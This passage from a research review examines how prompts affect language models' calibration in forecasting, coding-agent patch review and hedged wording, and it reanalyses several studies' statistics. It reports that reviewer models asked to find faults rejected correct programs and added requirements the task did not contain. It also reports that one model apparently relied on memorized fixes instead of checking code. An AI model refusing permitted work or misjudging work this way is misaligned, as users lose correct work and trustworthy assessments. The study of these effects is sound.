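| Explicit uncertainty sources | −0.005 | .774 | −0.010 | 14.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | .774 | −0.013 | 15.4 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | .774 | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | .794 | −0.009 | 16.5 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 0.000 | .997 | −0.004 | 13.7 |
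| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | < .001 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | < .001 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

Listing sources of uncertainty made no detectable difference to the Brier score. The forecasts were slightly further from 50% on average than the control forecasts, so listing didn't cause hedging either. Even a direct warning about overconfidence did not move forecasts closer to 50%.

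Asking for the list could still have a small benefit. Its estimated effect was −0.005, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.016 to +0.006. An improvement of 0.016 would be about 7% of a typical score in this study. But a prompt telling the models to take a deep breath had the same estimated effect as the list.

The main analysis may also have compared each prompt with the average prompt instead of the control, which was the intended baseline. Such a comparison would produce the pattern in its 37 estimates, which average almost exactly zero and are each about 0.005 higher than the simple average difference from the control.

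A second preregistered analysis used the simple averages. Only three prompts beat the control after correction. Two of them asked how often similar events happen, and the third asked for a general principle to guide the reasoning. The list of uncertainties did not beat the control (adjusted *p* = .151), and neither did the premortem or the pros and cons, though both came closer. This analysis ignores that forecast errors on the same question tend to be correlated, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

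The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of information. The other harmful prompt told them to write five candidate answers, evaluate each one, and select the most promising. Both prompts pushed forecasts away from 50% without making them accurate enough to justify the change. Selecting one answer also discards the uncertainty that the alternatives can indicate, whereas the more successful methods for factual questions divided the probability among the candidates.

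### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain what went wrong. Treating the failure as a fact is supposed to help them notice problems they would miss if they only asked whether the plan might fail.

Schoenegger and colleagues adapted this to forecasts by having the model imagine two futures a year from now, one in which the event has definitely happened and one in which it definitely hasn't. The model explains what led to each outcome and then gives its forecast. This is closer to the reasons for and against that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked for than to a list of unknowns, because the model explains outcomes rather than naming missing facts.

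The premortem wording also suited the questions poorly, because they resolved within weeks, not a year, and there is little to explain about why one December day was warmer than another. A premortem might do better on questions about plans or political decisions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a version of the premortem in which the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong, to make models name the facts that would most change their forecasts.

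### Little overconfidence to remove

The forecasts in this study were already close to 50%, so hedging had almost nothing to offer. Suppose we multiply every forecast's distance from 50% by the same factor $k$. If $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score becomes

$$\text{Brier}(k) = k^2 V - 2kC + 0.25 ,$$

where $V$ is the average of $(p-0.5)^2$ and $C$ is the average of $(p-0.5)(o-0.5)$. Pooling all the prompts, the published means and standard deviations give a $V$ of about 0.042. The four models had an average Brier score of 0.216, which makes $C$ about 0.038. The best choice of $k$ is then $C/V$, or about 0.9, and it improves the score by less than 0.001.

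On most tests with hard questions, a prompt can appear to help just by lowering confidence. That was not possible here, so a clear improvement in the Brier score would have been fairly good evidence of something better than hedging. It would not have proved better discrimination, because the score also improves when the average forecast moves closer to the share of events that happen. Schoenegger and colleagues did not separate these effects.

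The models also could not search for news, and their training data ended between five and fourteen months before the questions resolved. A model could have listed "recent news" as the key missing information for almost every question, which would give no reason to doubt one forecast more than another.

Other studies disagree about whether forecasting models are too cautious. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave lower probabilities than the prediction market to events that later happened, even though their prompts included market data. But looking only at events that happened makes any caution look like a mistake. To test whether models hedge too much, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a fixed formula to push every forecast away from 50%, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

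### Longer prompts and reasoning models

In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues used the same 100 questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. They tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more promising instructions from the first study, some were written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt generators, and some came from earlier forecasting research. They did not retest the instruction to list uncertainties.

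None of these prompts significantly improved the forecasts. The largest estimated improvement (−0.009, adjusted *p* = .985) came from a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, a premortem, imagined scenarios and a question about 100 similar cases. Another prompt had the model give reasons for both outcomes, state a probability, and then judge whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Its estimated effect was +0.004.

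One prompt significantly worsened forecasts, raising the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt, written by skilled human forecasters, asked the model to name two or three related statements, estimate the probability of the event if each were true, and combine the results. The researchers report that the reasoning models responded to prompts in largely the same way as the other models.

### Strategies that raise or lower every forecast

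A prompt can also change the score by making a model more likely to predict that events will happen. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found this in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* when they gave Google's PaLM 2 several strategies that help human forecasters, such as considering factors on both sides and breaking the event down into the steps it required. Their main comparison used 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees.

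| | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that didn't | Both weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
| Breakdown | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Human market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |

The plain prompt beat every strategy, and even the human market. But only about a quarter of the events happened, and PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities whatever the question. When Pratt and colleagues reworded each event as its opposite, the average probabilities of the event and its opposite added up to only about 86% instead of 100%. Asking for a rationale before the forecast raised the probabilities, which hurt the score because most of the events didn't happen.

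The plain prompt's lead over the breakdown strategy shrinks from 0.067 to 0.010 with equal weight on events that happened and events that didn't. The strategy of considering both sides still does worse than the plain prompt. However, equal weighting penalises a forecaster for correctly knowing that most such events don't happen.

The same effect may have influenced Schoenegger and colleagues' results. In their first study, the two prompts with the best Brier scores also had the lowest average forecasts, just under 43%, compared with 45.3% for the control. In the second study, forecasts under the harmful prompt averaged 50%. If most of the 100 questions resolved "no", lower forecasts would have scored better without any improvement in distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. However, combining the two best prompts from the first study lowered the average forecast to 38.4%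 and did not clearly improve accuracy.

### Confidence on prediction-market questions

Newer models can be overconfident about future events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five of them on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a set drawn from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions resolved after 1 October 2025. Nel prompted each model to consider uncertainty in its reasoning, answer yes or no, give a confidence, and be calibrated.

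| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration is based on an ECE that is probably much too high. GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the worst ECE. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should have given a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, apparently because it was reporting confidence in its own answer.

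For example, if GPT-5.2 said "no" with 95% confidence and was right, the ECE calculation treated this as a 95% forecast of an event that didn't happen. In the calibration table, its answers with at least 90% confidence are right only 34% of the time, but a separate table of its errors implies about 72%. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, but much less than its ECE suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have made the same mistake on many questions.

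The comparison is also between models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning effort of nine models, though they estimated existing statistics rather than future events. These models and two without extended reasoning gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but contained it between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but did not make them significantly more likely to contain the true value.

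Models were far more overconfident in both tests than on the 2024 questions, so a listing prompt had more overconfidence to reduce. Neither test compared prompts with and without a list of unknowns, so the effect of listing is unknown. The effect of instructing models to be calibrated is also unknown, because every KalshiBench prompt included that instruction.

### Newer models with notes and search

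Tests on newer models have mostly moved from single prompts to agents that search for evidence and keep notes. An exception is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read results from related experiments and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a line of cancer cells.

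Half the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, though it differs from staying too close to 50%. The models had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 for separating true hypotheses from false ones, yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always assigning 50%. Telling models to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Training a smaller model to achieve good probability scores improved both calibration and discrimination.

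Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent that kept something closer to a running list of unknowns. At each step of its search, the agent updated a written summary of its probability, its confidence level, the evidence for and against, and its open questions. The comparison agent had the same search tools and kept its full history, but did not write this summary. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better.

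On 400 questions, the summary improved the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points worse with it, which may be due to chance. Most of the gains were on prediction-market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. The Gemini models' forecasts also varied much less between repeated runs, so the summary may have helped them stay close to that price. Murphy suggests that the summary may also have led to better searches, but could not test this. The experiment also did not test the open questions separately from the rest of the summary.

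Identifying a specific unknown can improve a forecast, as one run shows. The agent was asked whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After learning that the US president had ordered the change, it stayed at 65% for several steps. In its final step, it noted that someone would have to edit the site's static map images by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The agent missed this detail in the other four runs, and the site did not make the change in time. This is only one example, but the agent's doubt came from a fact about the website rather than a general reminder that forecasts are uncertain.

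*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with and without a notebook as they forecast the same questions on several dates. The notebook carried the model's assessment, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. The Brier score improved for six models and got worse for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but largely because it produced fewer unusable answers. Where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook.

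Search tools, by contrast, improved the forecasts of all 12 models even without a notebook. GPT-5.5's Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it runs higher than the usual one. With search, the models also improved most between dates when more new evidence had appeared, while their forecasts without search hardly changed.

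## Coding agents told to look for bugs

Search improved forecasts by giving models new evidence, and a coding agent can get much of its evidence by reading the code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents judge code better if they have to look for bugs before stating their confidence.

GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large programming tasks that usually require changes to several files. For each task, the model wrote a patch (a proposed code change), and hidden tests determined whether it worked. A second agent built on the same model then read the task and the patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. This agent could read files, search the code and look through its history, but not run anything.

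The plain prompt told this reviewer to review the patch and give its estimate. The bug-hunting prompt began "Your job is to find problems" and told the reviewer to look for flaws, such as unhandled edge cases, and report them before giving its estimate. The bug-hunting prompt asks for faults instead of missing information, so it isn't quite a listing prompt.

The table gives scores for plain review, then for bug hunting.

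| Model | Patches that worked | Mean confidence, plain review | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Bug hunting reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in every model, though all three remained at least 20 points overconfident.

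The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini was also more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%). Kaddour and colleagues call GPT's result self-preference, but GPT's patches worked more often, so both models may have rated them higher because they were better.

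### Separating shift from signal

Most of the patches failed, so almost any prompt that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked where confidence fell:

1. For each patch, they subtracted the bug hunter's confidence from the plain reviewer's.
2. They averaged these falls separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.
3. They compared the two averages, counting only a selective shift as signal.

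| Model | Fall on working patches (points) | Fall on failing patches (points) | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | .70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | .18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | .09 |

GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount for working and failing patches. Gemini and Claude showed a more promising difference between the two, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that bug hunting gave these models "genuinely better signal". That conclusion is too strong, because neither model's difference was statistically significant. Only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked, so the averages for working patches are imprecise. All three models also attempted the same tasks, so the agreement between Gemini and Claude is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be.

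If every plain estimate were lowered by the average fall for that model (13 points for GPT, 15 for Gemini and 14 for Claude), the formula for a blanket cut gives Brier scores of about 0.32 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.28 for Claude. Bug hunting produced 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, so a blanket cut would have achieved at least three-quarters of the improvement in every model.

Even a real selective shift might come from agents recognising hard tasks rather than bad patches. Each model wrote only one patch per task, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate the chance of success from the task and the original code alone, before any patch existed. Claude's AUROC was 0.64, the same as when it hunted for bugs in the finished patch. GPT's was 0.62, higher than in either kind of review.

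Seeing a patch may make a reviewer worse at judging the task. For a change to the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, reasoning that the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without looking it up elsewhere. A plain reviewer that saw a plausible patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed. However, the confidence intervals for all these AUROCs overlap heavily, so the advantage of judging before seeing the patch is uncertain too.

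### How recalibration fixed GPT's ECE

For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues compared bug hunting with Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration. It replaces each stated confidence $c$ with

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac+b)}} ,$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ to fit the outcomes of past patches. Applied to GPT's plain reviews, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting.

This was possible because GPT's confidence hardly predicted success. The best-fitting $a$ was therefore close to zero, and the formula gave nearly every patch the same confidence, 35%, which was the overall success rate. As under Prompt A, this nearly eliminated ECE but left AUROC unchanged at 0.58.

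Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the formula to the same 100 tasks they tested it on, but the result suggests that they did. Even someone who knew GPT's long-run success rate exactly would typically miss the rate in a fresh sample of 100 tasks by about 4 points, so an ECE of 0.01 on new tasks would take some luck. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the formula to part of the data and applies it to the rest, could also produce such a low figure if they pooled the results. Even an ECE of 0.10 would be much better than 0.30.

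The paper reports recalibration only for GPT, but it would probably work about as well for Gemini and Claude. Giving every patch the model's average success rate would produce Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, all better than the scores from bug hunting. Recalibration could not produce the rise in Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, if that rise is real.

A poorly calibrated method can still be worth recalibrating. Kaddour and colleagues tested taking the higher of two estimates, one from before the patch existed and one from plain review. This gave GPT its best AUROC in the comparison, 0.68, but also its worst ECE, 0.44. A formula can correct the ECE, but with only 100 tasks, the high AUROC may be partly luck.

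### Doubt that grew during a task

Kaddour and colleagues also had each model judge unfinished work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. They asked the model whether the approach was sound and whether the agent had found the cause of the problem or showed signs of confusion.

| Model | Mean confidence at 25%, 50%, 75% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
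| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

By the 75% mark, Claude had gone from overconfident to underconfident, with a mean estimate of 17% against a true success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, and fell further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Kaddour and colleagues call this growing, uninformative doubt "cold feet". Gemini's AUROC improved between the first two checks, so its doubt may have been more useful.

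The paper's claim that bug hunting gives the best calibration ignores these estimates. At the 75% mark, GPT and Claude both had a lower ECE than when hunting for bugs, but their AUROCs were barely above chance. Someone choosing a method by ECE alone would therefore pick estimates that do almost nothing to distinguish successes from failures.

Other agents become more confident as they work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on 499 tasks from another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which raised AUROC at first. Then their confidence gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, and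 AUROC fell below its starting value. Only Kaddour's prompt told the model to look for signs of confusion, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

Confidence estimates made partway through a run may also come too early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the run. Final-step confidence was 15 points higher on correct runs and 6 points lower on incorrect ones. The proposed explanation is that agents keep changing their approach, so early confidence often concerns an approach they later abandon.

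Timing can't be the whole problem, because the plain reviewers in Kaddour's experiment saw finished patches and still had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. But four models tested by Zhang and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 when they stated their confidence after finishing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

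### A flaw found by reading the code

In one example, looking for bugs led to a better estimate. The patch was meant to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, include an extra identifier in its search results, and it added a single line to fetch that identifier. The plain reviewer saw that the line matched the way the code handled similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter followed the data one step further and found that the function that builds the response left out the new field, so users would never see it. The bug hunter gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

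Whether the response includes the field is missing information, which Walters and colleagues would call a retrievable unknown if a prompt could make the reviewer think of it. The bug hunter could also find the answer by opening a file. If the function had included the field, the same search would have been a reason to keep confidence high. A model answering a trivia question from memory can only note that it doesn't know something and guess how much to lower its confidence. Checking the code makes it possible to lower confidence in the bad patches but not in the good ones.

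Telling an agent to look for bugs doesn't guarantee that it will recognize a bad patch. In another case, the plain reviewer gave a patch a 92% chance of success, and the bug hunter found only "minor concerns" and gave it 85%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues did not report how often the flaws that bug hunters named were real, or how often those flaws caused a patch to fail.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, accept or reject 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong after applying stricter tests and rechecking the results. The models could run code and write their own tests. In most of their 205 rejections of wrong patches, they named the defect that made the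 patch wrong, according to AI models that classified the reviews.

Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review seemed to rely on a memorized fix, and 46% otherwise. Those patches may have been harder, but the difference is also consistent with Opus sometimes recalling a fix instead of checking the code.

### Bug hunting or just more work

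Agents told to look for bugs took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, against 12.7 steps and $0.23 for plain review. They may have done better because they read more code. Kaddour and colleagues did not compare them with plain reviewers that worked for as long, so we can't tell how much the instruction to find flaws contributed.

Shen and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. The extra work alone reduced the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted from 67% at low effort to 45% at high effort, while the number of correct patches it rejected stayed at 2 of 35. If we treat "accept" as high confidence and "reject" as low, its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

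The size of the benefit depends on what counts as a wrong patch. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may never have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Without those patches, the improvement no longer met the study's threshold for significance in any model, partly because so few patches were left. Even in the best setting, the agent accepted 45% of the wrong patches, so a review that finds no bugs is weak evidence that a patch works.

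### Bugs that aren't there

A reviewer told to find problems may also object to code that has none. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain any fault and propose a fix than when they gave only a verdict. Some models added requirements that the task didn't contain, and others raised concerns about extreme inputs or wrongly predicted that the program would crash.

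*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller effect. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the rejection rate for correct programs by 5.4 points, compared with an average of 18.8 in the original study. Some of the programs labeled correct had real defects. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

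The longer prompt caught hardly any extra bugs because the models already missed so few. It lowered the share of buggy programs they accepted from 1.0% to 0.8%. The programs were short, many had a planted bug, and the models mostly had no tools. When the models rejected a buggy program, other models judged that 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug.

Kaddour's agents, which were told to look for bugs, had far more failures to find, so extra suspicion did less harm. They still lowered their confidence in working patches by 5 to 11 points. On a project where most patches already work, that drop would affect most of the patches they review.

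## Models invited to express doubt

A coding agent told to look for bugs can search the code, but other prompts only suggest that the model should be unsure, without changing the facts it has. If confidence falls after such a prompt, the wording alone has lowered it. The wording of a prompt that asks a model to list what it does not know could have the same effect.

### Warnings that a medical case may be incomplete

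In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models answered each question as written, and then with three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest said that "some clinical details may be incomplete". The strongest said that the information might not be enough to make a diagnosis with certainty, and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The question and its four options stayed the same.

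In a second test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This removed only the right answer and left every symptom and test result in the question, though the researchers describe it as missing clinical information.

| Model | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
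|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

The strongest warning was false, since nothing was missing from the questions. It lowered confidence by only one to four points and hardly changed accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues see the small drop in confidence as a failure to take in uncertainty, but a false warning should have little effect on a well-behaved model's confidence. GPT-5 was 2 points underconfident without the warning and 4 points underconfident with it.

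The models' reaction to the missing answer is more worrying. GPT-5's confidence fell about ten times as much when no right answer was available as it did after the warning, and GPT-4o's fell about three times as much. But GPT-4o-mini reacted slightly more to the warning, and Llama and Mistral became more confident when the right answer was missing. GPT-5, Llama and Mistral each chose "insufficient information" less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the four options at random.

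Mean confidence is a rough guide here, because a model that correctly chooses "insufficient information" should be confident in that choice. GPT-5's ECE was 0.600, higher than its overconfidence of 0.499, so some groups of its answers were underconfident. Because the only right answer was "insufficient information", GPT-5 must sometimes have chosen it with low confidence. Part of its 12-point fall in mean confidence may come from these correct answers.

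The warnings did reduce confident mistakes in some models. For GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of all answers. However, a small uniform drop in confidence could have the same effect by moving many answers from just above 80% to just below it. The researchers did not report AUROC, so we can't rule that out. They also did not remove any symptoms or test results, so the experiment doesn't show how models react when a clinical fact is missing.

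### Whether hedging words match internal confidence

Inviting doubt can also change how a model words its answer. *MetaFaith* measures whether that wording is *faithful*, meaning that the model sounds as sure as it is internally. The measurement has three steps:

1. A second model splits the answer into separate claims and scores how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. For example, "possibly born in 1961" scores lower than "born in 1961".
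2. The first model answers the same question 20 more times. The share of these answers that agree with a claim is its internal confidence in that claim.
3. The researchers compare the two figures.

If claim $n$ has decisiveness $d_n$ and internal confidence $q_n$, the faithfulness of an answer with $N$ claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - q_n| .$$

Faithfulness differs from calibration because its formula doesn't include correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, without hedging, has perfect faithfulness but very poor calibration. Across the 16 models in the study, the relationship between faithfulness and ECE was mostly weak.

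The score for a whole set of questions gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness on each claim equals its internal confidence, so its overall score is about 0.5. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Asking them to do so raised scores by up to 0.2. Four differently worded requests worked about equally well, and the best one varied by model.

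Metacognitive prompts did better, scoring up to 0.24 higher than a simple request. They describe the model as good at sensing how likely it is to be right, and the most successful version also gives examples of hedging language. On questions about obscure facts, this version raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, while examples alone raised it to between 0.68 and 0.69. In all four models tested this way, the examples alone produced at least half of the improvement.

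A model can also get these scores by hedging every claim equally. Suppose its wording always expresses 50% confidence, while its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap between the two is then 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. This matches GPT-4o-mini's score with the metacognitive prompt, even though a reader can't use the hypothetical model's hedges to tell which claims to doubt.

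The scores therefore can't show that the models hedged in the right places. There is some evidence that models given the simpler requests did not. When the researchers compared average decisiveness with average internal confidence across question sets, they found a statistically significant correlation in only two of the 16 models. Still, human judges preferred answers from metacognitive prompts to those from a simple request 83% of the time. People may find hedged answers more useful or honest even when the hedges are not very selective.

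### Whether a model's hedges have their own meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. If "perhaps" always accompanied 80% internal confidence and "possibly" always accompanied 40%, a user could learn what each word meant. Liu and Cohan, who also worked on *MetaFaith*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing it.

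The study found that models' average internal confidence differed little from one hedge to another. Within a set of questions, these averages typically varied by only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The confidence associated with a given hedge also changed with the subject. Using a hedge's average to predict internal confidence in a new sentence gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same set of questions, but 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set.

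Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets, but the ranking included sentences without any hedge, and these accounted for much of the agreement. When Liu and Cohan left them out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user of these models learns more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is.

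Metacognitive prompting made the hedges even less distinct in all four models tested. Their variation fell from 29% to 13% of the mean in Llama 3.1-8B, and from 22% to 15% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. This strengthens the suspicion that the prompts improve faithfulness partly by encouraging similar hedges everywhere. The hedges still had some use, because wrong answers tended to contain hedges associated with lower internal confidence. This was partly because models hedged differently on hard sets of questions.

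Models asked to discuss uncertainty can also express doubt without identifying a reason for it. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by models with 150 by people. General remarks about complexity or uncertainty, with no specific evidence or limitation attached, were twice as frequent in the models' essays. But the models were told to "engage honestly with uncertainty", and the human essays were already published articles, so the instructions may explain the difference.

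### Phrases that change confidence

The words a model writes while reasoning may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on seven open models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option after reasoning. They then used a regression to find phrases of one to five words that predicted higher or lower confidence.

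In a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, "perhaps" and "really stuck" predicted lower confidence, while "looking" and "yes" predicted higher. Less intuitively, "option perhaps answer" (with the small words removed) also predicted higher confidence, and "I am unsure" was not among the influential phrases. When the models instead rated their confidence from 1 to 10, the influential phrases in the regression were broadly similar.

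This doesn't show that the phrases change confidence. A model may write "really stuck" because the question is hard, which would also explain its low confidence. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with higher confidence, and told them that such phrases lead to overconfidence. A second prompt left out the remark about overconfidence, and a third encouraged the models to use the phrases. The table gives the ECE for each prompt.

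| Model | No instruction | Avoid phrases, with remark | Avoid phrases, no remark | Use phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen-7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron-8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
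| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

With the remark about overconfidence, avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in six models and raised AUROC in six. Nemotron's AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.637. Without the remark, Nemotron's ECE hardly improved, and Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 mini improved much less than they had with it. In these three models, much of the effect seems to have come from the remark.

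The last column is a bigger problem for the claim that these phrases cause overconfidence. Ozaki and colleagues write that encouraging the phrases made the models more overconfident, but ECE fell in five of the seven models. Some of the instructions apparently disrupted the models' answers altogether. When Phi-4 mini was encouraged to use the phrases, its accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 24.5%, about what guessing would give. Qwen 2.5 got only 27.4% right even before any instruction, far too low for a model of its size, so its large improvement is hard to interpret.

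The researchers also directly lowered the probability of generating the phrases. This is a cleaner test because the model receives no extra instruction that could act as a hint. ECE fell in several models, and accuracy mostly stayed stable when the reduction was small, which is better evidence that wording can affect confidence. In a control that told models to avoid random phrases, ECE rose in all seven models, but accuracy also fell, by as much as 47 points, so the control doesn't isolate the effect on confidence.

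Lower ECE also didn't reliably mean better discrimination. In one check, Ozaki and colleagues used three sets of questions to find the phrases, then told five models to avoid those phrases on two other sets. ECE fell in all five models, but AUROC also fell in three, including by 0.157 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.176 in Phi-4 mini.

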